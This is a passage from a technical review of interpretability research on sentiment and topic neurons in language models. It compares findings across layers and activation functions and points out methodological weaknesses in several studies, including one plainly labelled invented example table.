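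The team found hardly any highly predictive neurons when they used a neuron's mean or maximum activation over the words of the text instead of its activation on the prompts. Training the prompts may therefore have created the selectivity, so the team repeated the search on SST-2 with untrained prompts. The best neuron scored 78.1 per cent with random prompts and 83.3 per cent with an instruction written by a person, but only 52.8 per cent in a copy of the model with random weights. Much of the selectivity was therefore present before prompt training, which strengthened it or made it easier to read.

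The model also relied on these neurons. Adding random noise to the activations of the top neurons reduced accuracy much more than adding it to randomly chosen neurons. The researchers also tested a reduced model. In the upper nine of the twelve layers, they kept only the top 2 per cent of neurons active, about 550 in total, and fixed the rest at their average activations. With soft prompts trained for this reduced model, accuracy on SST-2 was still 89.3 per cent. This is good evidence that a few hundred neurons are nearly enough for the task when attention and the first three layers are intact. It does not show whether the model needs the best neuron in particular.

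### A direction supplied by narrow neurons

GPT-style models process text from left to right and normally have no trained prompts. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues searched GPT-2 and Pythia for a sentiment direction in the residual stream, rather than a sentiment neuron in the MLP layers. Their study predates the one on neuron modes. Their training texts followed the template "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb] it", filled with either favourable or unfavourable words.

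Five methods of calculating the sentiment direction, including taking the difference between the two class averages and using the weights of a trained classifier, gave similar results in GPT-2 Small. The cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, whereas their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.024. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.) The direction also worked outside the template. In ordinary web text, words at one extreme were mostly favourable and those at the other mostly unfavourable, with a large neutral region between them.

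To test whether the model used the direction, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of real film-review phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the residual stream that lay along it. This reversed the answer of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters in 53.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for a random direction. The model therefore uses sentiment along such directions, but the size of the effect depends a lot on how the direction is found. The researchers got 53.5 per cent with a direction they had optimised to change the model's answers on the template sentences, and 17.4 per cent with the simple difference between averages.

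In GPT-2 Small, they traced the template task to nine attention heads, which collect sentiment from the adjective and verb and pass it to the end of the prompt. They studied neurons much less closely, and only in an appendix. They compared each MLP neuron's output vector with the sentiment direction d, then read the top-activating passages of a few neurons whose vectors were unusually well aligned with it. One neuron fires on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another on negative words after "didn't" or "doesn't". A third fires on "but" after "not bad", and a fourth on "however" and similar phrases after something negative.

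None of these is a general sentiment neuron. Together, though, neurons like them could keep the direction accurate. The amount of sentiment that an MLP layer adds at one position is

sentiment added = sum over neurons of activation × (w_out · d)

If the "hesitate" neuron has an activation of 4 and w_out · d is 0.5, it adds 2 to the favourable side. This corrects for "hesitate" usually sounding unfavourable. A hundred neurons, each active on its own phrase, could make such corrections across all kinds of text even though none responds to praise in general.

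Tigges and colleagues picked the neurons by their outputs, so the examples do not rule out a general sentiment neuron. This search would have missed a neuron that fires on any praise but outputs something else, such as a prediction that the reviewer will recommend the product.

### Sentiment on a comma

The same study found that models also store sentiment on tokens that have none of their own, which it calls summarisation. One test gave a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters short stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model had to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". In the sentence "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", the comma comes right after the statement of John's preference.

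The researchers took the information that attention passes from parts of the story to later tokens and replaced it with information from a version in which the preferences were reversed. They held the attention patterns fixed so that the model could not compensate by attending to other tokens. Replacing the preference phrases together with their commas reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers by 75 per cent. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38 per cent, and replacing only the two commas, which summarised those phrases, reduced it by about as much, 37 per cent.

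Changing the punctuation had more effect, relative to changing the phrases, when the rest of the story was further away. In a version with full stops instead of commas, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases when the rest of the story followed immediately, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 tokens of irrelevant text were added after each phrase.

The result was similar on real reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected SST reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. Removing the sentiment direction from every token in every layer reduced accuracy to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the 38-point drop from removing it everywhere, even though many of those commas did not end an opinion.

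Summarisation explains how an MLP neuron can respond to sentiment on a comma. Suppose c is the part of the residual stream that would be there after any comma, and attention has added an amount s of sentiment along the direction d. The neuron's input is then

w_in · (c + s × d) = w_in · c + s × (w_in · d)

If w_in · c is −1 and w_in · d is 2, the input to a ReLU neuron after praise (s = 1.5) is 2, so its activation is 2. After a complaint (s = −1.5), the input is −4 and the activation is 0. The token is a comma both times, so the whole difference comes from the earlier text.

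Someone who read this neuron's top-activating passages might see a list of commas and label it a punctuation neuron. Averaging its activation over every comma in a corpus would also hide the effect, because the average would mix commas after praise with commas after complaints. Comparing the neuron's activations on the same punctuation mark after favourable and unfavourable clauses should work here, as the similar comparison did for the token "return" in different programming languages. Reading a neuron on the last token of a passage, often a full stop, may also work better for sentiment than for most topics.

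Something similar had been seen in the recurrent network. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a short account of the original work, follows the unit through the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film". The unit's value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral. RoBERTa's soft prompts may play the same role as the commas, since they have no meaning of their own and the model can gather information about the whole text there. Wang and colleagues found the predictive neurons at these prompts. Nobody in these studies looked for MLP neurons that respond to sentiment at ordinary punctuation, so their existence in GPT-style models remains a prediction.

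### More than one direction

In October 2026, Du and colleagues tested how much of sentiment a single direction captures, using their paired texts that describe the same event with a good or a bad outcome. They again studied a direction in the residual stream, together with small groups of further directions, in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. For each pair, they subtracted the model's representation of the text with the bad outcome from that of the text with the good outcome. They defined the shared sentiment direction as the average of these differences over the training events.

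The direction was very stable. On new events, the average difference for any type of tone or audience had a median cosine of at least 0.95 with it. But the direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of the difference between a single pair of texts. The averages align more closely because averaging over many events cancels what is particular to each one, such as whether the bad outcome was a confusing message from a restaurant or a broken toaster.

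After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still tell more often than chance whether a pair was, for example, formal or casual, so some of what remained depended on how the text expressed the outcome. They also found directions for tone at right angles to the sentiment direction, and used them to steer Llama as it generated text. A judging model rated the steered text as the better match for the intended tone in 92.8 per cent of comparisons, and the outcome stayed good or bad as requested in 98.7 per cent of texts. Tone and sentiment can therefore change separately, at least in short synthetic sentences. A neuron that reads only the shared direction should respond to praise in any tone, while one that also reads the tone directions might respond mainly to enthusiastic praise. The study did not examine neurons, so neither kind has been tested.

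In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (November 2026) studied sentiment through emotions. They analysed eight directions in the residual stream of two small Qwen2.5 models, one each for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. They computed the directions from comments in the GoEmotions dataset, then applied them to tweets labelled positive or negative.

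A classifier given only a tweet's eight emotion scores identified its sentiment correctly 88.7 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 90.7 per cent in the larger one. Random directions gave 53 to 54 per cent, and the full residual stream gave 91.7 and 93.5. So the emotion directions contain most of the sentiment information that a simple classifier can extract from tweets. With the emotion scores, accuracy fell to about 80 per cent on sentences from film reviews.

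It is less clear whether the models use these directions. Removing all eight reduced accuracy on tweets by more than 9 points in both models, while removing the same number of random dimensions reduced it by less than 1 point. But the emotion directions also account for much more of the residual stream's total activity, so removing them changes it more. When Khan and colleagues scaled the removal down to the size of the random one, it reduced accuracy by only 2.4 points more than random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. For film reviews, the difference was about 0.6 points in both models and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

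The researchers had already inspected the sample of 600 tweets, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. The emotion directions also overlap heavily with an ordinary sentiment direction. Between 41 and 67 per cent of the sentiment direction's squared length lies within the space that the emotion directions span, so even the effect on tweets may come from general sentiment rather than particular emotions.

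### Sets of neurons for related concepts

Two other studies from 2026 did search MLP neurons for concepts related to sentiment. In April, *Psychological Concept Neurons* looked for sets of neurons selective for five personality traits, including agreeableness and negative emotionality. It ranked them by average precision on questionnaire statements, as described earlier, and then raised or lowered their activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

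The sets of neurons were very large, and changing them shifted the model's representation of a trait much more easily than its behaviour. In one experiment, changing the top 30 per cent of neurons in layer 16 shifted the output of a probe, which read the trait from the residual stream, to the intended trait in up to about 80 per cent of cases. Changing neurons only in that layer had almost no effect on the model's own answers. Changing 30 per cent of neurons across the whole model, roughly 138,000, shifted those answers to the intended trait at most about half the time, and often to a different trait instead.

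Even the shift in the probe is weak evidence that these neurons are special. The study raised each neuron's activation to near its highest value on statements about the target trait. Setting a third of a layer's neurons to such values would probably push the probe toward that trait even if the neurons were chosen at random, and the study has no comparison with random neurons. It also found that the sets of neurons for different traits overlapped less than chance would predict, but its method favours this result whether or not the model keeps the traits separate. The negative examples for each trait were statements about the other four, so a neuron that responded strongly to two traits would have scored poorly on both.

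In October, Basu and colleagues searched for a set of MLP neurons that respond to aggression in English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Japanese. They used activation entropy to find the most selective neurons in each language, and kept those selected in all seven. They then built a safety tool that monitors this shared set while the model generates text.

The label "aggression" is too broad for these texts. The aggressive examples came from a collection of harmful requests involving technology, and a language model wrote the harmless ones. A polite request for dangerous instructions therefore counts as aggressive, and the texts include no angry restaurant reviews. The texts in other languages were machine translated from the English, so a neuron selected in all seven languages probably does not depend on particular words, but it could still respond to dangerous technology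 or to a difference in content between human and machine writing.

One side effect of the tool suggests that the neurons respond partly to subject matter. The tool lowered the quality of the models' news summaries by up to 7.6 points on a standard measure, although it left most other tasks almost unchanged. Basu and colleagues explain that articles about violence or crime can activate the neurons even when the task is harmless. A neuron that fires on a sober report of a robbery is responding to the topic, not to an aggressive tone. The tool's good safety results cannot establish what the neurons respond to, because the tool also steers the residual stream and sometimes replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

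### One neuron or many

Most of the evidence suggests that in transformers many neurons contribute to sentiment and none is indispensable. RoBERTa needed a few hundred neurons to classify reviews almost as well as with all of them, and the known GPT-2 neurons that write to the sentiment direction are each limited to a few phrases. Du and colleagues' results make it even less likely that a single neuron represents sentiment, since one activation cannot represent both how favourable a text is and how it expresses that.

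But much of this evidence comes from studies that looked for directions in the residual stream and found them. A model with a clear sentiment direction could also have one MLP neuron that tracks it almost perfectly. None of these studies tested this by comparing the best single neuron with the direction on the same texts, at punctuation as well as on emotional words. RoBERTa's best neuron matched the whole model on two-way sentiment, which is a reason to expect that some neurons would do well.

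The 2017 network's training data and recurrent design may also have made a sentiment unit unusually likely to develop. The network was trained only on reviews, where the reviewer's opinion affects a large share of the words. Sentiment helps predict text less often in a general corpus, so a model trained on one may benefit less from dedicating a neuron to it. OpenAI recommended testing whether a broader corpus would produce an equally informative representation. The network also had to carry the sentiment forward at every byte, whereas a transformer can store it at the position of a comma and retrieve it later. Training a transformer on the same reviews would help to separate these explanations. If it developed one dominant sentiment neuron, the corpus would be the more likely cause; otherwise, the recurrent design would be.

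## Comparing layers

The recurrent network of 2017 had a single layer, so its sentiment unit had to be in that layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and researchers can find candidate topic or sentiment neurons in many of them. The usual view is that early layers process words, middle layers represent subjects and moods, and late layers choose the next token. Most of the evidence for this dates from 2020 to 2023 and concerns neurons in general. How well this view holds up depends partly on how researchers compare the layers.

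### The best neuron and the share of selective neurons

Researchers can compare layers by their best neuron, to find a good detector, or by their share of selective neurons, to measure how widely each layer responds to a topic. The figures in this table are invented and describe a search for football neurons in a 32-layer model with 10,000 neurons per layer, using 200 football texts and 200 others.

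| Layer (invented data) | Best AUROC | Best AUROC with shuffled labels | Neurons above the shuffled best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 150 (1.5%) |
| 14 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 60 (0.6%) |
| 27 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 900 (9%) |

Layer 14 has by far the best detector but the smallest share of selective neurons. This could happen if a few neurons in the middle of the model detect football and many later neurons use that information to predict particular words. Reporting only the best neuron would locate football selectivity in the middle of the model, while reporting only the share would locate it near the end. The share also depends on the cutoff, and at 0.9 layer 27 would have no selective neurons.

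### A baseline for each layer

AUROC is unaffected by differences in activation size between layers, but it depends on how often neurons fire. If a neuron is at zero on 90 per cent of the texts, most comparisons between texts are ties, and its AUROC varies by chance only about half as much as it would without ties. This is why the shuffled score for layer 4 is lower. If a researcher used 0.61 as the cutoff in every layer and only 40 of the 150 neurons in layer 4 passed, layer 4 would have a smaller share than layer 14 instead of a larger one. Shuffling the labels and repeating the search separately in each layer prevents this error.

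AUROC can also undervalue neurons that rarely fire. A neuron that fires on 20 per cent of football texts and on nothing else has perfect precision, but its AUROC is only 0.6. A minimum firing rate can exclude such neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the usual entropy method discards some neurons whose activations are distributed differently in one language, because those activations seldom rise above zero in any language. A single minimum firing rate for the whole model would discard more neurons from the layers where firing is rare.

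How researchers select neurons can predetermine the result of a layer comparison. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranks neurons by how much they add to an emotion direction and takes the same number from every layer. This is a reasonable way to choose neurons for an intervention, but it can't show which layers have more of these neurons. Basu and colleagues instead put the neurons of all layers in one list, which can show where selective neurons are concentrated, provided that the scores are comparable across layers.

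When comparing models with different numbers of layers, depth should be given as a fraction of the total. The tenth layer is 63 per cent of the way through a 16-layer model but only 28 per cent of the way through Qwen3-8B. Some papers number layers from 0 and others from 1, and Durrani and colleagues count the initial token vectors as a layer. Misreading the numbering by one layer shifts the depth by 17 percentage points in a six-layer model.

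Even layers at the same depth may not be comparable. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so the first MLP layer receives only the current token, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. That layer therefore cannot contain a neuron that responds to the topic of a passage. In GPT-2, attention runs before the MLP, which is why Gibson could find neurons for subjects such as astronomy in the first layer.

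### From words to subjects

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that neurons change with depth. It describes a neuron's reading vector as a "key" that matches certain texts and its output vector as a "value" that makes certain next tokens more likely. The study sampled ten random neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, a graduate student read the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most strongly and noted any pattern that at least three of these beginnings shared.

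The students classified each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated last word, or semantic, such as a recurring topic. Shallow patterns were more common in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. For example, a neuron in layer 1 fired on text ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 fired on text about television shows. In a test that did not rely on readers' judgement, Geva and colleagues removed the last token from the texts that most strongly activated each of 1,600 neurons. Activations changed less in the upper layers, as expected if those neurons respond to more than the last word.

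This is good evidence of a general trend, but weaker evidence about topic neurons. "Semantic" patterns included sentences that end with a time range, which is not a topic. The average neuron had 3.6 patterns, so a neuron with one semantic pattern might also respond to several other things. The study also did not compare neurons with random directions, which in BERT produced patterns as readily as the coordinates did. The upper layers may simply receive more information about topics, and then even a random mixture of their neurons would seem more semantic.

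Also in 2020, Durrani and colleagues compared layers by training one classifier on all the layers of a model at once, then counting how many of the units most important to the classifier came from each layer. This classifier has to distribute its weights among the layers. Training a separate classifier on each layer often does not show which layer matters most, because several layers can perform about equally well. In one model, the first layer was the best at identifying parts of speech, but the next two were almost as good.

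In most of the models, units for parts of speech and word meanings were mainly in the lower layers, and units for sentence structure were in the higher layers. BERT was the exception, with important units in every layer. These units were coordinates of each layer's output, and none of the tasks concerned topics or sentiment. The method can also understate the role of later layers, because the residual stream carries information forward and the penalty on the classifier's weights can reduce its use of duplicated information.

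*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes three stages in models with up to 64 layers. Neurons in early layers often combine tokens into words, such as one that fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Neurons in middle layers respond to more abstract properties, such as a number that counts people or a clause that describes music. Neurons in late layers help the model write words that span several tokens. When the model is writing "stragglers", one fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token.

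Elhage and colleagues call this picture very preliminary. They chose the examples informally, from models with an unusual activation function, and some of the early neurons do not fit a simple division between words and contexts. Three of them respond to the token "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans. Each responds to the token only in a particular context, so the model must already have some information about the language.

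In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons mainly in the middle layers of Pythia models. The neuron for Go code, for instance, is in the seventh of 16 layers. They searched for the best neurons, so their results do not show which layers have the largest share of selective ones. Durrani's team studied a similar property and found units for foreign words mainly in the final layers of all four of their models. The difference in depth could come from the models, the units, or the task, since recognizing a foreign word in an English sentence differs from recognizing a passage in French.

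Gibson's first-layer neurons are a clearer exception to the usual summary, since they identify subjects from little more than a weighted count of words. Middle layers probably matter more when the subject depends on how words combine. For example, a passage containing the words "pitch", "match" and "draw" could be about football or cricket, and the model may need to process several phrases to distinguish between them.

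### Crowded and idle early layers

Whether early layers have too few neurons for their concepts or more than they need is less clear. The signs of superposition that Gurnee and colleagues found in the weights of early layers suggest crowding. Their argument starts with n concepts, only one of which can be present at a time, stored as n equally spaced points on a circle of radius α. Each concept has its own ReLU unit, whose reading vector is the concept's point, plus a constant b. When the concept present is at an angle θ from the unit's own, the unit's activation is

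ReLU(α² cos θ + b)

The unit should output 1 for its own concept and 0 for the nearest others, which gives

α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n))

b = −α² cos(2π/n)

Going from five concepts to ten raises α from 1.20 to 2.29 and lowers b from −0.45 to −4.24. Storing more concepts in the same space therefore requires longer reading vectors and more negative constants. The team multiplied the length of each neuron's reading vector by its constant and found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the MLP layers.

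As they acknowledge, the argument gives every concept its own neuron, so it shows crowding in the residual stream that the neurons read from, not in the neurons themselves. They expect something similar when there are fewer neurons than concepts, but note that other factors could produce the same weights. The measurement also does not carry over directly to Llama models, whose MLP layers have no bias terms.

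In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either zero or active. In the first half of each model's layers, many neurons were "dead", meaning they never fired on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70 per cent were dead. The second half had no such group. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often.

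Many of the live neurons in the first half responded to particular tokens or short sequences. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if it met two conditions:

- At most five tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations.
- It fired at least 95 per cent of the time when one of those tokens appeared.

The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, only about 0.2 per cent of its neurons. Many responded to variants of one word, such as "school" and "Schools". No layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers covered over 10,000 because each detected mostly different tokens. Token-level selectivity therefore extends beyond the first two layers.

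The team's explanation is that early layers deal with fairly few simple patterns, so a large model can give many of them their own neurons. Both this and the evidence of crowding could be true, despite the apparent conflict. There are far more possible phrases than the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary, so a model might give some tokens their own neurons and still make phrases share, as the compound words do in Pythia. The models also differ in size. A layer of the largest OPT model has 4.5 times as many neurons as a layer of Pythia 1B, which provides the clearest examples of sharing.

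Dead neurons may not be spare capacity either, because a ReLU neuron that is at zero on all of the training text also has zero gradient, so training cannot easily bring it back. Some neurons that seem dead may respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. In either case, counting them lowers the share of selective neurons. If 7,000 of the 10,000 neurons in layer 4 of the invented example were dead, the 150 selective ones would be 1.5 per cent of all neurons but 5 per cent of the live ones. Both figures are worth reporting.

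### Emotion neurons in newer models

Recent layer profiles concern emotion rather than topic. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (April 2026) looked for MLP neurons selective for six emotions. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the neurons' activation was low through the first 25 layers, then rose sharply to a peak at the top. In the 70-billion-parameter version, activation was high in both the earliest and the latest layers. Neither result fits the idea that emotion is represented mainly in the middle layers.

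However, both profiles could have more to do with how often neurons fire than with emotion. The study kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest value of

−(sum over the six emotions of P × log P)

where P is the share of an emotion's tokens on which the neuron fires. Unlike the entropy score for languages, the formula as written does not rescale the six values to add up to 1. A neuron that fires on 0.1 per cent of tokens for every emotion scores 0.04, and one that fires on 99 per cent of tokens for every emotion scores 0.06. A neuron that fires on half of the angry tokens and 5 per cent of the others scores 1.10. The rule would therefore prefer two unselective neurons to one that is clearly selective for anger. The rise at the top could also reflect larger activations there in general, which a comparison with other neurons from the same layers would reveal.

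The study's interventions do not clearly show how the layers differ. Weakening the chosen neurons reduced accuracy most in the top layers, but those layers also contained the most chosen neurons. Setting the neurons to zero raised accuracy for five of the six emotions. The method that did reduce accuracy was designed to increase in strength whenever accuracy on a separate set of texts did not fall.

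Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, also suppressed emotion neurons in different ranges of layers and varied the proportion they suppressed. They concluded that models process emotion in a complex way across many layers.

Probes on the residual stream suggest that emotional signals are clearest around the middle layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probe accuracy in Llama 3.2 1B stopped improving noticeably after layer 10 of 16. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) similarly summarises earlier work as finding the clearest emotional signals at mid-depth and little gain in the final layers.

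These results may be consistent with emotion neurons in the later layers. A probe on the residual stream reads everything that earlier layers have added, so once the emotion is easy to detect, accuracy can't rise much. Neurons in later layers may still respond strongly to that information and influence which words the model predicts. The pattern across layers could also depend on which tokens are tested. Sentiment reaches a comma only after attention has moved it there, so neurons may become selective in later layers at punctuation than at emotional words. A fair comparison would test neurons and probes on the same tokens in the same model, with a shuffled baseline for each layer.

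### Matching neurons at different depths

To decide whether neurons in two layers do the same thing, researchers need to know whether an output vector means the same thing in both layers. Geva and colleagues found evidence that it may not. For each neuron, they compared the token its output vector promotes most with the token that followed the text that activated the neuron most. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance. One explanation they offered was that the lower layers represent words differently from the model's final output.

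Shone and Dunlap found in 2026 that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes that explanation less likely for newer models. Early neurons may fail Geva's test because they do something other than promote the next word. In the largest OPT model, for example, a neuron in layer 10 fires on "school", promotes "girl", "boy" and "district", and suppresses "school" itself. More than 80 per cent of the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found suppress the tokens that trigger them. These effects can be read in the model's vocabulary well before the final layers, but the token a neuron promotes most is not necessarily the one that comes next.

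If output vectors keep their meaning across layers, their cosine similarity can help match neurons in different layers. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between two random vectors is typically within about 0.016 of zero. If a neuron in layer 12 and one in layer 25 have output vectors with a cosine of 0.8, they change the residual stream in similar directions and may be redundant. Real output vectors are not random, so a better baseline is the similarity of other pairs from the same two layers.

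Neurons that promote similar words can respond to different inputs. The neuron in layer 12 might fire only on the word "striker" and the one in layer 25 throughout a match report, even if both promote football words. Their influence can also differ, because the residual stream usually grows longer with depth and each layer rescales it before using it. A vector of length 5 is a tenth as long as a residual stream of length 50 but only a fortieth as long as one of length 200, so the later neuron may need a much larger activation to have the same effect.

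## Comparing activation functions

The clearest topic and sentiment neurons described so far come from Pythia, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, which all use the activation function GELU. Most current models use a different one. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) traces the change from ReLU in the original transformer to GELU in BERT and the early GPT models, and then to SwiGLU. The activation function determines what counts as a neuron firing, and so how to score the neuron. It may also affect how many neurons have one clear meaning. No published study seems to have compared topic or sentiment selectivity across activation functions, so the comparisons below concern interpretability in general.

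### Zeros and small negative values

Let x = w_in · r be a neuron's input. Three common functions are

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

GELU(x) = x × Φ(x)

Swish(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Swish, also known as SiLU, is one part of SwiGLU.

| Input | ReLU | GELU | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −0.75 | 0 | −0.170 | −0.241 |
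| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |

A ReLU neuron is either active or at exactly zero, so researchers can count dead neurons in ReLU models. A GELU neuron is almost never at exactly zero. Its activation falls to a minimum of −0.17 at an input of about −0.75, then rises back towards zero as the input becomes more negative.

Counting activations above zero gives the same result for ReLU and GELU, because both are positive only when the input is. Scores based on the order of activations, such as AUROC, can differ. Suppose a neuron's inputs are 2, 1, −0.5 and −0.5 on four football texts and −3 on each of four recipes. The inputs separate the two groups perfectly. With ReLU, two of the football texts tie with the recipes at zero, and the AUROC is 0.75. With GELU, those two texts have an activation of −0.15, which is lower than the recipes' −0.004. The AUROC drops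 to 0.5, the level expected by chance, only because GELU reverses the order of some negative inputs. Setting negative activations to zero before scoring brings the AUROC back to 0.75.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained GELU models with GPT-2 Small's architecture and found that about 60 per cent of neuron inputs were below −0.75.

### Competition between neurons

SoLU, the softmax linear unit, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

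SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in the layer. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger inputs getting much larger shares. For the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the shares are about (0.476, 0.024, 0.476, 0.024). Multiplying each input by its share gives about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so the two large inputs almost completely suppress the small ones. For (1, 1, 1, 1), each share is ¼ and the result is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A single large input keeps most of its size. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0).

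Elhage and colleagues designed SoLU in 2022 to discourage superposition. It leaves the activation for a concept almost unchanged when one neuron represents that concept, but shrinks the activations when the concept is spread over many neurons. A SoLU neuron's activation therefore depends on the rest of the layer as well as on its own input. A neuron that responds to football could receive the same input on two passages but activate much less on the one where another neuron in the layer is strongly active.

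On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The researchers restored performance by adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the layer's average activation from each activation and divides the result by the standard deviation. With this step, each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size.

### The 2022 experiment

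To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. The largest had about 50 billion parameters. The models in each pair had the same settings, except that one used SoLU and its LayerNorm. The team picked 60 neurons from each model, 600 in total, and some of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each came from.

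A rater spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. The rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. For the SoLU models, the raters looked at activations from before the LayerNorm.

In the four smaller sizes, about 35 per cent of neurons in the ordinary models passed, compared with about 60 per cent in the SoLU models. This gap of about 25 points was repeated at all four sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the figures were 33 and 42 per cent. With 60 neurons per model, that 9-point gap is only about one standard error and could easily be chance.

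Elhage and colleagues did not know why the largest model benefited less. Its neurons might represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater would be less likely to recognise in two minutes, or SoLU might work differently in very deep models.

The raters also disagreed about the size of the effect. Two of them marked about 40 per cent of the ordinary neurons and 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. The third also marked about 60 per cent of the SoLU neurons, but only about 20 per cent of the ordinary ones, apparently because this rater was less willing to ignore small activations.

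As a control, the team trained a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and rated 60 of its neurons. The share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the shares in the ordinary and SoLU models. So some of the improvement may come from the LayerNorm, although 60 neurons are too few to say how much.

### What LayerNorm lets through

The LayerNorm that restored performance may also have restored superposition. In a layer of four neurons, a concept shared by the second and third might produce the inputs (0, 1, 1, 0). SoLU reduces these to about (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0), and LayerNorm, ignoring the scale and shift it learns in training, turns them into (−1, 1, 1, −1). Inputs of (0, 4, 4, 0) would give activations about five times larger after SoLU but the same result after LayerNorm. Someone who ranked passages by activation before LayerNorm would therefore put the weaker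 case far down the list, although later layers receive the same signal in both cases.

The result changes when another neuron is strongly active. Inputs of (4, 1, 1, 0) become about (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) after SoLU and (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) after LayerNorm. The second and third neurons, which share a concept, now exceed the fourth by only 0.03, instead of 2. Elhage and colleagues suggested that some concepts in SoLU models have their own neurons and dominate when present, while others are spread over many neurons and have an effect mainly when nothing stronger is active.

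They found some evidence for this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. One of the researchers checked whether about a thousand passages fitted that description. Unrelated passages were much more common after LayerNorm than before it, particularly among weak activations. The check was informal and not blinded, but the researcher thought the difference was too large to be an artefact.

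The team later lost confidence in the rating method. In a note added after publication, they explain that top-activating texts show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it fires strongly. They had hoped this would usually predict whether it has one meaning in general, but further experiments made them doubt it, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations. They no longer considered the method a good guide for choosing architectures.

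The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that SoLU makes the strongest activations of many neurons easier to describe. A SoLU neuron could fire on football in all of its top 20 passages and still contribute to many other concepts after LayerNorm. A test of topic selectivity should score these models both before and after LayerNorm.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

A SwiGLU neuron has two reading vectors, w_gate and w_in, and multiplies the results:

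activation = Swish(w_gate · r) × (w_in · r)

Gemma models use GEGLU, a similar function with GELU in place of Swish. The neuron is strongly active only when both terms are far from zero, and its activation can be positive or negative. The table shows the four combinations of 2 or −1 for the gate's input and 3 or −3 for the other term.

| Gate, w_gate · r | Other input, w_in · r | Activation |
|---|---|---|
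| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 |

A positive gate allows large activations of either sign, while a negative gate allows only small ones and reverses their sign. A positive activation can therefore arise in two different ways.

*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) demonstrates a tool that lists passages separately for each combination of input signs, using one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model. The neuron's output vector promotes "again". Its strongest positive activations, up to 3.48, have no obvious theme. When both inputs are negative, which happens on 17 per cent of tokens, the largest activations often fall where "again" is a likely next word, such as after "once". These activations never exceed 1.58, so an ordinary list of top passages would have missed them.

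For topics and sentiments, researchers should at least score the positive and negative poles separately:

positive part = max(activation, 0)

negative part = max(−activation, 0)

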